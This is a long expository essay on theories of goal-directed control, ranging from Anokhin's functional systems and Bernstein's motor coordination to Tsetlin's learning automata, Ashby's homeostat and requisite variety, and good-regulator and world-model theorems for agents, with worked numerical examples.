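Anokhin got the idea of reverse afferentation from the crossed-nerve experiments of the early 1930s. His group joined nerves crosswise, connecting a nerve centre to a part of the body it had not served before. After the operation, the old commands have the wrong effects, and the animal has to replace the functional system that the surgeons destroyed. Anokhin concluded that it can do this only if signals about the results of its actions keep reaching the nervous system.

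The argument is sound, because a nervous system without information about results could not tell a good new command from a bad one. This supports the seventh stage, reverse afferentation, but does not require the third, in which the animal forms a description of the result in advance. An animal could recover without such a description by trying one thing after another until something worked, as Ashby's homeostat did.

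The main evidence for the acceptor itself is an experiment that Anokhin and Strezh published in 1933. They trained a dog to go to the right-hand trough at one musical tone and to the left-hand trough at another, and gave it 20 grams of dry bread on either side. When the dog no longer made mistakes, they put dried meat in one of the plates on the left. The dog ran to the left as usual, found the meat and showed an orienting reaction before eating. When a dog expected meat and found bread, it held back and sometimes refused the food.

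A dog that only reacted to food would have eaten without pausing in both cases. The dog's hesitation suggests that it had prepared for a particular food. But an unusual smell in the trough might also make a dog stop and look, even if it had expected nothing.

Another experiment addresses this objection. The dog learned that a flash of light meant food on the right and a tone meant food on the left, and then the experimenters gave it food on the left after the flash. Both troughs were familiar and equally far away, and the food was equally valuable in both. Even so, the dog often left the food alone for a long time, looking from one trough to the other, and its breathing changed markedly. Only the combination of signal and side was new, so the dog must have stored some information about which side went with which signal.

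Anokhin also cited recordings of the brain's electrical activity. After a light has repeatedly followed a sound, the sound alone alters the rhythm over the visual part of the brain before any light appears. The brain is clearly preparing for the light. But the light meets no need of the subject, so the recordings are evidence of prediction and have no bearing on goals.

Later members of the school studied single nerve cells. Alexandrov (2015), in *Cognition as Systemogenesis*, describes an experiment by Shvyrkova and Shvyrkov in which identical flashes of light led an animal either to seek food or to defend itself. Different sets of cells in the visual cortex became active in the two cases. This is good evidence that what an animal is about to do affects even how it processes a flash, as afferent synthesis would require. Alexandrov goes much further and argues that each nerve cell is itself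 a goal-seeker, which fires to obtain the substances it needs from other cells. The experiment does not show this, because a cell that merely responded to its inputs would also behave differently if hunger or fear had changed those inputs.

### Wanted or predicted?

Anokhin's school describes the acceptor inconsistently, sometimes as a goal and sometimes as a forecast. When describing it as a goal, Anokhin equated its appearance with the moment a person forms an intention, and the animal keeps trying until the result matches it. When the acceptor is a forecast, the brain assembles it from memories of what similar acts have led to. Konstantin Sudakov combines the two descriptions when he writes that the acceptor "anticipates the required result".

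Powers's comparator uses only what the organism wants, and von Holst and Mittelstaedt's uses only what it expects, but Anokhin's acceptor has to use both. Zilov reports that the acceptor also receives copies of the commands to the muscles through side branches of the main nerve pathway, which makes it similar to von Holst and Mittelstaedt's scheme.

A trained dog ordinarily both wants and expects bread, so the distinction between a forecast and a goal makes no difference. But someone in a dentist's chair may expect pain without wanting it. If the acceptor were a forecast, the pain would match it and count as success. If it were a goal, there would be a mismatch throughout, even though nothing surprising had happened.

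The two readings also imply different corrections. The animal should change its actions when a result differs from what it wants, but change its prediction when a result differs from what it predicted. Anokhin mostly describes the animal as changing its actions until the result fits the established acceptor. Under that rule, a dog that finds its food on the left after the flash would have to keep looking on the right, when it needs to learn that the flash now means left.

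A comparator that measures only the difference between expected and actual sensations also cannot explain why the dog ate the meat when it expected bread but balked at the bread when it expected meat. The difference between the two foods is the same in both cases, so the comparator would give the same output. Something else in the dog must register which food is better.

Anokhin's school calls the useful result the "system-forming factor", meaning that it selects the nerves, muscles and glands that will take part and makes them cooperate. But the result arrives at the sixth stage, when these parts have already been working together for some time. If the anticipation of the result organises them, it is hard to see how the result itself could also be the system-forming factor.

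Alexandrov answers that a model of the future result exists before the action and causes it, so the future does not have to cause the past. The knight's description of the Grail likewise exists before he finds it. But by answering this way, Alexandrov also concedes the objection, because the anticipation, rather than the result itself, now organises the act, and the anticipation may be wrong. For example, a dog can run to the right with its muscles perfectly coordinated and find the trough empty.

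Zilov's account suggests a better reply, that the actual result reorganises the system after the act, through feedback. Anticipation then organises the current act, and the results of earlier acts explain why the dog anticipates what it does. For newborn animals, those earlier results must have been their ancestors'. Zilov notes that in a developing hand, the nerves serving the grasping muscles are complete while many other forearm muscles still lack theirs, so the infant will be able to grasp before it has ever obtained anything by grasping. The result can therefore form the system over a lifetime or over generations, but not during the act that produces it.

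### A model and a critic

Anokhin thought that machines able to "look into the future" at each step would have a considerable advantage over those of his day (quoted in S. K. Sudakov, *Physiological Mechanisms of Anticipation of Result of Future Behavior*, 2019). Red'ko and colleagues tried to design such a machine. Theirs is an "animat", a simulated animal with needs such as energy and reproduction. Each of its functional systems contains two neural networks. One, the model, predicts what situation each possible action will lead to. The other, the critic, estimates how good a situation is. The design thus separates prediction from evaluation, which the acceptor had combined.

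At each step, the animat receives a number *r*, positive for a reward and negative for a punishment. "Good" is measured by *V*, the critic's estimate of the total of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that is four steps away counts as 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

At each step, the model predicts the next situation for every available action, and the critic puts a value on each prediction. The animat usually takes the action with the highest value. With a small probability ε it takes a random one instead, so that it continues to explore. Then it observes what actually happened and learns from two separate errors. The difference between the predicted and the actual situation corrects the model. The critic's error is

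δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Suppose a step brings no reward, γ is 0.9, and the critic valued the old situation at 8 and values the new one at 10. Then δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 1. The result is slightly better than the critic estimated, so the critic adjusts its weights to raise the value of the old situation. If δ had been negative, the critic would have lowered that value.

The two errors explain much of what a single comparator could not explain about Anokhin's dogs. Suppose the sight of bread has a value of 10, the sight of meat has a value of 20, and seeing the food brings no reward itself. A dog that has learned to expect bread will value its current situation at 0.9 × 10 = 9, and one that expects meat will value it at 18. The numbers are invented, but the signs of δ depend only on the dog preferring meat to bread.

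| Expected | Found | Is the model right? | δ | What the dogs did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | Bread | Yes | 0 | Ate as usual |
| Bread | Meat | No | +9 | Hesitated, then ate |
| Meat | Bread | No | −9 | Held back, sometimes refused |
| Food on the right | The same food on the left | No | 0 | Looked from trough to trough and ate after a long delay |

The orienting reaction occurs whenever the model is wrong, whatever the value of δ. The sign of δ then determines whether the dog takes to the food or balks at it. The design does not explain why a hungry dog would refuse bread altogether, because bread is still worth more than nothing, so the animat would eat it.

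Red'ko and colleagues also include a counterpart to the orienting reaction. If the prediction misses by more than a set amount, the animat raises ε and tries many more random actions. This is cruder than the dog's reaction, because the dog looks around before it acts.

The animat's functional systems form a hierarchy, with survival at the top, the main needs below it and particular tasks further down. A higher system can activate a lower one, wait for its report and then compare the result with the prediction. A danger signal can interrupt a search for food. Only one system is active at a time, as with TOTE units, whereas in Powers's hierarchy several are active at once.

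Turning Anokhin's scheme into equations changed it in at least two ways. First, Anokhin's animal decides and then forms the acceptor, but the animat has to predict the results of all its options before it can choose among them. This fills the gap that Zilov had admitted in the account of decisions. Second, the animat no longer holds a description of a required result until the world matches it. When a prediction fails, the animat changes its model. It pursues reward, which the designer must define, so the reference value that Anokhin had moved inside the organism is partly outside again. In an earlier design, Red'ko and colleagues had let higher systems set explicit goals for lower ones, and they suggest that a further component could work like Powers's reference signal.

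The 2004 paper describes a design for simulations but reports no simulation results. It shows that the two roles of the acceptor can be separated, but not how well such an animal would survive. *Cognitive architecture based on the functional systems theory* (2018), which also tries to build on Anokhin's work, lists the goal and the anticipation of the result as separate basic notions.

S. K. Sudakov, a physiologist at the Moscow institute named after Anokhin, divides the acceptor in a similar way. The "informational" part holds the predicted features of the result, while "anticipatory reinforcement" depends on how important the result is and how likely the animal is to achieve it. In Sudakov's account, the animal feels pleasure in advance if the chance is above 50 per cent and anxiety if it is below. The informational part corresponds roughly to the model and anticipatory reinforcement to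 the critic, but a critic has no such threshold. It would give a 40 per cent chance of meat worth 20 a value of 8, which is well worth running for, while Sudakov would expect the dog to be anxious. Both could be true of the same animal, since it may be anxious about a risk that is still worth taking.

The two accounts disagree more directly about dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In an experiment published in 1998, Hollerman and Schultz found that monkeys' dopamine cells were very active while the animals were learning a task and still made many mistakes, and that the activity fell as the task became automatic. They interpreted the activity as an error signal. It behaves like δ, which shrinks to zero once the critic's estimates are right. S. K. Sudakov instead attributes the activity to the pleasure of expecting a likely but uncertain reward. Hollerman and Schultz also found that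 the activity dropped at the moment when an expected reward was due but failed to arrive. A negative δ predicts this drop, but the pleasure of anticipation does not obviously explain its timing.

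## How can one goal govern many loosely connected parts?

Anokhin's functional system brings together whatever nerves and muscles a result requires, but Anokhin explained little about how they divide the work. Bernstein made this his main research question.

### More joints than the task needs

The arm's joints can move in seven independent ways, called degrees of freedom. Lancaster University's *Degrees of freedom (or Bernstein's) problem* counts three at the shoulder, one at the elbow, one in the twist of the forearm and two at the wrist. It counts 26 at the level of the muscles. Three numbers are enough to fix a fingertip's position, so infinitely many combinations of joint angles put the fingertip in the same place, as *Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal* points out. For example, the elbow can swing while a finger stays on the table.

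The brain cannot determine a limb's movement by sending a fixed command, because the command's effect depends on the limb's position, speed and load. *How Morphological Computation Shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents* quotes Bernstein's conclusion that the "motor effect of a central impulse cannot be decided at the centre".

*Forward to Bernstein* (Biryukova and Sirotkina, 2020) describes, for example, how Bernstein recorded two famous pianists playing octaves at different speeds in the late 1920s. At a slow tempo, the turning forces at the wrist and elbow changed independently, with pauses in between. As the tempo rose, they became coordinated, and above 400 strikes a minute the hand swung like a weight on a spring, driven by the muscles of the forearm and upper arm. Because the pianists' arms moved differently at fast and slow tempos, even when striking the same keys, Bernstein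 advised against learning fast passages by playing them slowly.

Bernstein's 1923 study of hammering, as Biryukova and Sirotkina describe it, compared the efficiency of two strokes, one in which the upper arm swings out to the side and one in which the whole arm stays in a vertical plane. He judged both by the final speed of the hammerhead, so he was already defining success by what the tool did and treating the joints as means. The sideways stroke was faster, partly because it makes better use of the strongest shoulder muscle. His recordings of hammering are famous for a different finding, that the tip of the hammer varies less from blow to blow than the joints do.

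Later studies of stone-knappers, who shape stone by striking it, provide better evidence about variation. *Tool use ability depends on understanding of functional dynamics* reports Rein and colleagues' finding that knappers coordinate their joints to keep the path of the hammerstone's working point steady. Novices varied more, though perhaps only because they hit too fast.

A tool can be steadier than the arm that holds it if errors at one joint offset errors at another. Suppose that errors at the shoulder and at the elbow each typically shift the tool's tip by 3 millimetres. If the errors are independent, the tip typically misses by √(9 + 9), or 4.2 millimetres. If the elbow tends to cancel the shoulder's errors, with a correlation of −0.9, the typical miss falls to √(9 + 9 − 16.2), or 1.3 millimetres, even though each joint varies as much as before.

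Biryukova and Bril measured all seven joint angles in knappers of four levels of skill. The best experts combined their joint movements in the most varied ways, and the weakest learners in the least varied. This fits Bernstein's phrase "repetition without repetition", his name for solving the same task afresh each time. But the experts also had the least joint movement that made no difference to the hammerhead. This fits slightly less well with a popular modern reading of Bernstein, which holds that the nervous system corrects errors that affect the task and tolerates the rest. Experts would have no reason to reduce harmless variation unless it had some drawback. Perhaps it takes extra effort.

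Bernstein also thought that the nervous system groups joints. In recordings of people eating with a spoon, he and Salzgeber found that the arm's seven degrees of freedom fell into three groups, which leaves far fewer things to coordinate. Physiologists call such a group a synergy. *Understanding and Synergy* places synergies at the second-lowest level of Bernstein's hierarchy of movement control. The higher levels, which evolved later, handle more complex tasks and are easier to train.

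### The required future

All the joints work toward what Bernstein called the required future, the state that a movement should bring about, which the brain represents beforehand. In the 1950s he described a loop for reaching it. One element supplies the required value and the senses supply the actual one. A comparator computes the difference, another element translates it into terms the muscles can use, and a regulator adjusts the muscles.

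Unlike a thermostat's setting, the required value changes from moment to moment. Someone reaching for a glass 40 centimetres away might need the hand to be 25 centimetres out at one instant and further out the next. If the hand is only 22 centimetres out at the first instant, the correction is 3 centimetres.

Bernstein and Anokhin agreed that a reflex arc cannot explain this, and that the brain has to describe a result before acting and then compare it with what happens. But Anokhin's acceptor checks the outcome, such as bread in the mouth, while Bernstein's comparator works throughout the movement. Bernstein started from a motor task and paid much less attention than Anokhin to the need behind it. He also distinguished the future the organism requires from the future it forecasts, which avoided much of the confusion over whether the acceptor is a goal or a prediction.

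The comparator does not solve the original problem, though. The translating element in Bernstein's loop has to convert an error such as "three centimetres short" into changes in many muscles, and infinitely many sets of changes would correct it. The loop does not specify how one set is selected.

### Least interaction

Gelfand and Tsetlin studied this problem mathematically. Tsetlin knew Bernstein well, and in 1957 he helped patent an artificial hand that responded to electrical signals from the wearer's muscles. Levin (2015), in *M. L. Tsetlin and Development of Mathematical Simulation in the USSR*, writes that Gelfand and Tsetlin compared choosing a movement to minimizing a function of many variables by combining small local improvements with longer jumps. Their 1962 paper, *Some methods of control for complex systems*, addressed the general problem.

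Their principle of least interaction relies even less on a central choice. Each part of the system treats incoming signals, whether from its surroundings, other parts or a higher centre, as a sign that something is wrong, and changes what it is doing until the signals die down. A higher centre can still influence the parts by changing the conditions under which they receive signals, without working out a command for each one.

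Suppose the shoulder and the elbow together have to move the hand 10 centimetres. The shoulder has contributed 2 centimetres and the elbow 2, so the hand is 6 short, and both joints receive this error as a signal. Each moves the hand by a quarter of the error, or 1.5 centimetres. The error falls to 3, then to 1.5, and so on towards zero. If someone holds the shoulder still, the elbow makes up the whole difference, though more slowly. The final combination of joint positions depends on where the joints started and what got in their way, and nobody chose it in advance.

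This arrangement can go wrong in two ways. First, if both joints respond to the full 6-centimetre error, each moves the hand 6 centimetres, so the hand overshoots by 6 and swings back and forth for ever. The more parts there are, the smaller the share of the error each must correct. Second, a part can stop the error signals by blocking them instead of correcting the error. An elbow with a severed sensory nerve receives no error signals, wherever the hand is. Least interaction therefore produces useful behaviour only if doing the task is the easiest way for each part to stop the signals.

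### Tsetlin's automaton

From 1961 until his death in 1966, Tsetlin worked mainly on machines simpler than a joint. Levin traces this work to Tsetlin's wish to understand, and if possible improve, the society he lived in. Tsetlin wanted a theory of groups in which each member solves a much simpler task than the group as a whole.

His learning automaton chooses between two actions, here Yes and No, and after each choice receives a reward or a penalty. With a memory of depth 3, it has six states:

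Yes 3 – Yes 2 – Yes 1 – No 1 – No 2 – No 3

The automaton answers Yes in any of its three Yes states and No in any of its No states. A reward moves it one state outwards, away from the middle, unless it is already at the end. A penalty moves it one state inwards, or from Yes 1 to No 1, which changes its answer. An automaton in Yes 3 therefore needs at least three penalties before it switches.

Suppose Yes brings a penalty 20 per cent of the time and No 60 per cent of the time. With a depth of 1, the automaton switches after every penalty. Because Yes is penalized a third as often as No, the automaton stays on Yes three times as long on average, so in the long run 75 per cent of its answers are Yes. With a depth of 3, rewards move it far from the middle much more often on the Yes side than on the No side, and the share of Yes answers rises to about 97 per cent, even though the automaton doesn't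 store either penalty rate.

More memory does not always help this much. If one action is penalised 60 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent, even the better action usually fails, and penalties keep pushing the automaton back to the middle. It chooses the better action at most 75 per cent of the time, however deep its memory.

### A game with a referee

Tsetlin's best-known collective game, now called the Goore game, puts many automata under one referee. A project sheet from Carleton University gives the rules. In each round, every automaton votes Yes or No. The referee counts the Yes votes and sets a probability of reward, which is highest when the count matches a target number. It then decides separately for each automaton, rewarding it with that probability and otherwise penalising it, regardless of how it voted.

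Take three voters, A, B and C, each with a depth of 3, and a target of exactly one Yes. When the count is right, the referee rewards everyone for certain. When it is wrong, each voter has only a 20 per cent chance of a reward. One possible run goes like this:

| Round | A | B | C | Yes votes | Rewarded | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes 2 | Yes 1 | Yes 1 | 3 | C | A, B |
| 2 | Yes 1 | No 1 | Yes 2 | 2 | B | A, C |
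| 3 | No 1 | No 2 | Yes 1 | 1 | All | None |
| 4 | No 2 | No 3 | Yes 2 | 1 | All | None |

The vote never changes from round 3 onwards. C ended up as the Yes voter by luck, and in another run it might have been A or B. No voter receives the count, the target or the others' votes.

The group is certain to reach the correct count eventually. Whenever the count is wrong, there is some chance that the voters who need to switch receive enough penalties to do so while the rest receive rewards. Because the number of states is finite, the probability that this never happens is zero.

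If even the right count brings a reward only 90 per cent of the time, a run of bad luck can break up a successful vote. Each extra memory state makes this roughly nine times rarer. According to the Carleton project sheet, a group of Tsetlin automata with large memory optimises the referee's criterion in the long run.

### When the group fails

Reaching the target can take a very long time. Suppose there are 100 voters, the target is 10 Yes votes, and every other count gives the same low chance of reward. Until they hit the target, the voters have no reason to favour either answer, so they behave like 100 tossed coins. Tossing 100 coins gives exactly 10 heads about once in 7 × 10¹⁶ tries. A referee can help by gradually raising the chance of reward as the count gets closer to the target, as the standard rules do, but each voter's own vote still has little effect on its chance of reward.

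Depth also makes a group slow to change. If the referee in the three-voter game moves the target, penalties outnumber rewards 80 to 20, so an automaton moves towards switching by about 0.6 states a round. An automaton at the end of its chain takes about 5 rounds to switch with a depth of 3, and about 500 with a depth of 300. If the referee miscounts, the voters settle just as firmly on the wrong total.

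A different failure arises when the members compete. Suppose two automata each choose one of two feeding places, worth 10 and 4, and split the food if they choose the same one. If both choose the better place, they get 5 each. Neither gains by leaving, since the other place offers only 4, so they stay, though they would collect 14 in total instead of 10 if they separated. Tsetlin's school studied a remedy called the common fund, which pools the food and divides it equally. Each automaton then gets 7 if they separate and 5 if they don't, so both do better by separating. In a large group, however, a member that finds a better place receives only a tiny share of the gain, which brings back the learning problem of the 100 voters.

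Members of the school also applied such models to radio stations that have to coordinate their signal strengths, since each station's signal is noise to its neighbours. Karpov, in *Коллективное поведение роботов* (Collective Behaviour of Robots), credits this work with laying the foundation for mobile telephony, which seems to overstate its role. He is much more critical of later robot swarms, whose builders often gave impressive demonstrations without explaining the mechanism. He also objects to the habit of citing ants as proof that simple parts are enough, because a red wood ant has about a million nerve cells, a good memory and a job that it can change when necessary.

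### An orchestra without a conductor

These ideas reached the study of organisations partly through winter schools at Komarovo, near Leningrad, which met for ten to fifteen days a year from 1961 to 1970. Kirtchik reports that the participants came to agree that nobody can describe a large system fully enough to control it from the centre, because it is too complex or uncertain, or because that would take too much computation. Viktor Varshavsky, who had worked with Tsetlin, and Dmitry Pospelov later presented the alternative to a general audience in *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor* (1984). In their picture, local interactions between the members regulate the whole.

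The Goore game shows what such an organisation might do without. A ministry that wants 3 of its 10 factories to make spare parts could count the factories making them, pay bonuses according to the count and let the managers switch, all without announcing a plan. It would not need to know which factories were best placed to change, but it would also have no way of picking them, since the game settles on any three. The ministry would still have control without giving commands, because it would decide that the number was three. The title's image of an orchestra without a conductor has a similar limit, because each player still has a score describing the part to play, while Tsetlin's voters have no such description.

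This makes it hard to say where the group's goal is. Bernstein put the required future in the brain, and Powers gave every loop a reference signal, so in both theories the goal could in principle be found inside the organism. Inspecting automaton C would show only that it was in state Yes 3. Yet if an experimenter forces C to No, penalties follow, the automata change their votes, and the group returns to one Yes, perhaps now from A. The group restores the total even when a different automaton supplies the Yes, much as a knapper's joint movements vary while the stone follows a steady path.

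If the referee then stops handing out rewards and penalties, the voters stay in their states and the total remains at one. But when the experimenter forces C to No again, nothing restores the total. Without the referee, the group can keep producing the right total but no longer pursues it, so the pursuit depends on the arrangement of rewards as well as on the voters.

In the Goore game, the goal is in the referee, whose rule contains the target. This is less true of the two automata at the feeding places. With a common fund they separate, and they separate again if someone pushes them together, although neither the automata nor the rule for dividing food contains any instruction to separate. Somebody may have set up the fund to get that result, in which case the goal was that person's. But the automata would behave the same way if the same payoffs had arisen by accident, and then the goal,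 if there was one, would not be represented anywhere.

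## Must a good controller contain a model of what it controls?

Tsetlin's three voters seem to control without knowledge, since they settle on the referee's total without storing the target or the count. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that the best and simplest controllers cannot work this way, because each must be a model of the system it controls. If they were right, we could learn something about a machine's internals just by seeing that it controls well.

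The answer depends largely on what "model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and several other things that researchers call world models. The kind that matters most for control is an internal representation that a system can use to predict the effects of its actions.

### Essential variables and the homeostat

Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the vital quantities an animal has to keep within limits, such as body temperature and blood sugar. He defined adaptive behaviour as behaviour that "maintains the essential variables within physiological limits" (quoted in Berrisford, 2019, *Some commentary on Ashby's cybernetics*).

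Ashby noticed that "adaptation" covers two processes. An animal that shivers in the cold is using a mechanism it already has, but something must first have produced that mechanism. The homeostat carries out both processes. It has four units, each with a magnet that moves a needle. The needle's position determines the current that its unit sends to the others, and their currents move the needle in turn. If the connections are suitable, a displaced needle returns to the centre through ordinary feedback. Otherwise, the needle swings to the edge of its range, and a switch gives its unit new connections from a random list. Each unit's switch has 25 positions, so the machine has 390,625 (25⁴) possible arrangements. It keeps switching until all four needles stay near the centre.

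Ashby called this ultrastability, which *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes as feedback on two levels. A fast loop corrects the needles, and a slow one replaces the fast loop when it fails.

The homeostat never predicts what a new arrangement will do. If only one arrangement worked and the machine tried one at random every second, the search would take four and a half days on average. In practice many arrangements worked, but an animal with a falling body temperature would do much better if it could rule out the bad ones in advance.

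### Eight disturbances and two responses

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what any regulator can achieve. Suppose there are eight equally likely disturbances, numbered 0 to 7, and the regulator can subtract either 0 or 1 from each. It does best by subtracting 1 from the odd numbers and 0 from the even ones, which still leaves four different outcomes (0, 2, 4 and 6).

No plan can reduce the eight disturbances to fewer than four outcomes. Under either response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, so each outcome can come from at most two disturbances, one for each response. Each bit doubles the number of possibilities, so the eight disturbances carry 3 bits and the two responses can remove at most 1, which leaves at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

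The general law uses entropy, written *H*, which is the average number of bits needed to specify which possibility occurred. For disturbances *D*, responses *R* and outcomes *Z*,

H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

The law holds if, for any fixed response *R*, different disturbances *D* give different outcomes *Z*. Anyone who knows the response and outcome can then work out the disturbance, so *R* and *Z* together must carry at least as much information as *D*.

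The law can fail without that condition. For example, a well-insulated room with no furnace stays at almost the same temperature in eight kinds of weather. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* states that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralise every disturbance, but this short version of the law needs the condition too.

The law concerns the number of responses available to a regulator and doesn't specify how the regulator chooses among them. For example, a furnace with eight settings won't keep a room at the right temperature if its regulator selects the wrong one.

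### The theorem of 1970

Conant and Ashby gave the example of a hunter shooting at a passing pheasant. The system's state *S* covers the bird's flight, the wind and everything else outside the hunter's brain that matters to the shot. The regulator's action *R* is what the brain does, and the outcome *Z* is where the shot goes. A fixed rule determines *Z* from *S* and *R*. Each state has a fixed probability, and a regulator is defined by how likely it is to take each action in each state. The best regulator minimizes the entropy *H*(*Z*), so that the outcome varies as little as possible.

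An example adapted from *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) illustrates the theorem's short proof. Cold, mild and hot days are equally likely. A regulator keeps the room comfortable on mild and hot days, but on cold days it tosses a coin to choose between heating, which makes the room comfortable, and doing nothing, which leaves it chilly. The room is comfortable five times in six, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. Always heating on cold days reduces the entropy to zero, because the room is then always comfortable.

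The same argument works in general. If a regulator in some state chooses at random between actions with different outcomes, it can lower the entropy of the outcomes by shifting probability towards the one that is already more common overall. The best regulator therefore never randomises between actions with different outcomes. It might still randomise between actions with the same outcome, but that is needless complexity, and removing it leaves exactly one action for each state. This mapping from states to actions is what Conant and Ashby meant by a model. In their words, the regulator's actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping".

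Conant and Ashby drew large conclusions from their theorem. Engineers could build a model first without worrying that it was a waste of time, and neurologists could assume that a brain, so far as it regulates well, models its surroundings. They conceded that some equally successful regulators are not models, but held that all of these are more complicated than they need to be. Dmitry Pospelov also wanted a model of the situation before anyone tried to control it.

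Conant and Ashby mainly had in mind regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance. A thermostat responds to an error, so the room must cool a little before the furnace comes on. A cow's brain also has an error-correcting centre, but when icy air blows past the cow, its blood warms without cooling first, because its cold skin has already triggered extra heat. Similarly, the hearts of Shidlovsky's dogs sped up before the obstacle. Acting this early requires a reliable link from the cause to the right response, so it is easy to see why Conant and Ashby thought good regulation needs a model.

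### What the proof leaves out

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the 1970 paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" he had seen in mathematics. One of his objections is that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state exactly. A real hunter has to estimate the wind from moving leaves, and the theorem leaves out this estimation, which is most of what people ordinarily mean by using a model.

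Another objection is that almost anything can count as a model. A regulator that copies the system's state to its output qualifies. So does one that always takes the same action, if that action gives the most predictable outcome. This second regulator's "model" maps every state to the same action, so nobody could learn anything about the system from it.

The theorem also doesn't account for which outcomes people want. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit, or about 177 Celsius. The entropy of the room's temperature is close to zero, so the thermostat counts as an excellent regulator by the theorem's 1970 standard.

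These objections succeed. The theorem shows that a regulator that observes the full state gains nothing by randomising, but this has little to do with models. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the proof to outcomes that are partly random, though this alone does not make a constant response a model.

### Many tasks, one memory

Wentworth repaired the theorem by giving the regulator many possible tasks. The regulator sees some evidence, stores a memory of it, and only then learns which task it faces. Suppose the chance of rain is either 60 or 70 per cent, depending on the morning clouds. If the afternoon's task is always to accept or refuse an even bet on rain, the regulator should accept in both cases, and its memory need not separate them. But if it might instead be offered, for 65 pence, a ticket that pays a pound if it rains, it must remember which chance it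 was, because it should buy at 70 per cent and refuse at 60. Wentworth proved that with enough different tasks, the smallest memory that allows the best possible decisions holds exactly the probabilities of the system's states, given the evidence.

That estimate describes how things stand now, but predicting what an action will do takes more. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agents that keep making good decisions when someone alters their environment in many ways. They proved that, in almost all such problems, an outsider can work out from the agent's decisions which variables influence which, and how strongly. The outsider blends two alterations in different proportions and looks for the blend at which the agent's decision changes. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate.

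Their proof requires that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. This holds for a program that labels photographs, but not for a thermostat, which turns on a furnace that warms the room. The theorem therefore does not cover control in the cyberneticians' sense. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

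### Questions about a lift button

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with control directly. Its environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent. The chances of moving between states never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching several states in order. It never acts at random, and for goals with up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

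The proof shows how to infer probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a lift button works 30 per cent of the time, and a robot must raise one arm and then press the button ten times. The robot succeeds if it raises its left arm and the lift comes at most *r* times, or if it raises its right arm and the lift comes more than *r* times. When *r* is 2, the left arm gives a 38 per cent chance of success and the right arm 62 per cent, so a perfect robot raises its right arm. When *r* is 3, the chances are 65 and 35 per cent, so it raises its left. An observer who sees the robot switch arms between *r* = 2 and *r* = 3 can infer that the button works between about 26 and 36 per cent of the time. With 100 presses, the range shrinks to about one percentage point.

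If *P* is the true probability of a transition and *P̂* the estimate, Richens and colleagues proved that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a probability of 0.3, goals of 101 steps and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate has about the same bound if its goals run to 1,001 steps. By contrast, they also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals one step ahead without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work.

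Competence at every goal of a given length is a demanding requirement. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals. They could still recover the transition probabilities from these agents, and the average error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a version that requires only good average performance and allows random choices. Suppose one option succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the other 20. An agent that always picks the worse option loses 75 per cent of the achievable success, so an agent that loses only 3 per cent can pick it at most 4 per cent of the time. If the options succeed 51 and 49 per cent of the time, an agent with the same 3 per cent loss can pick the worse one up to about three times in four. Good performance therefore guarantees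 only that an agent knows the differences that matter to its tasks.

Nayebi also covered agents that see only part of their environment, and Yamin and colleagues showed what such an agent has to remember. For example, a driver should keep left in Britain and right in France, even at a junction that looks the same in both. If nothing in view shows which country it is, a driver who does well in both must have some memory that differs between them, though it need not amount to a map of either country.

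Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the lift-button argument to hidden states. The goals in this argument concern the real state of the world, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The controllers in Powers's theory have goals of this kind. For example, the thermostat with a lamp under its thermometer can keep the reading on target while the room is cold.

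Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubted that one standard of competence can cover everything. They proved that an imperfect agent that acts only on the current state will fall below any given standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore check one transition at a time, such as logging in to a website, on which a whole task may depend. But their main checking procedure takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent's behaviour fits a known environment but can't discover how an unknown one works.

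All the proofs that use either-or goals can be criticized for building their conclusion into their assumptions. Asking a robot whether the lift will come more than three times in ten is very close to asking how often the button works. An agent that chooses well every time has in effect answered a series of questions about the environment's probabilities correctly. The result is still useful, since the questioner needs only the agent's choices and doesn't have to inspect its circuits, but it is less surprising than the title "General agents contain world models" suggests.

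### Beliefs that an observer supplies

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) redefined "having a model" so that every successful regulator has one. An observer chooses a "good set" of conditions, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. The regulator succeeds if there is some collection of good situations that it never leaves once inside.

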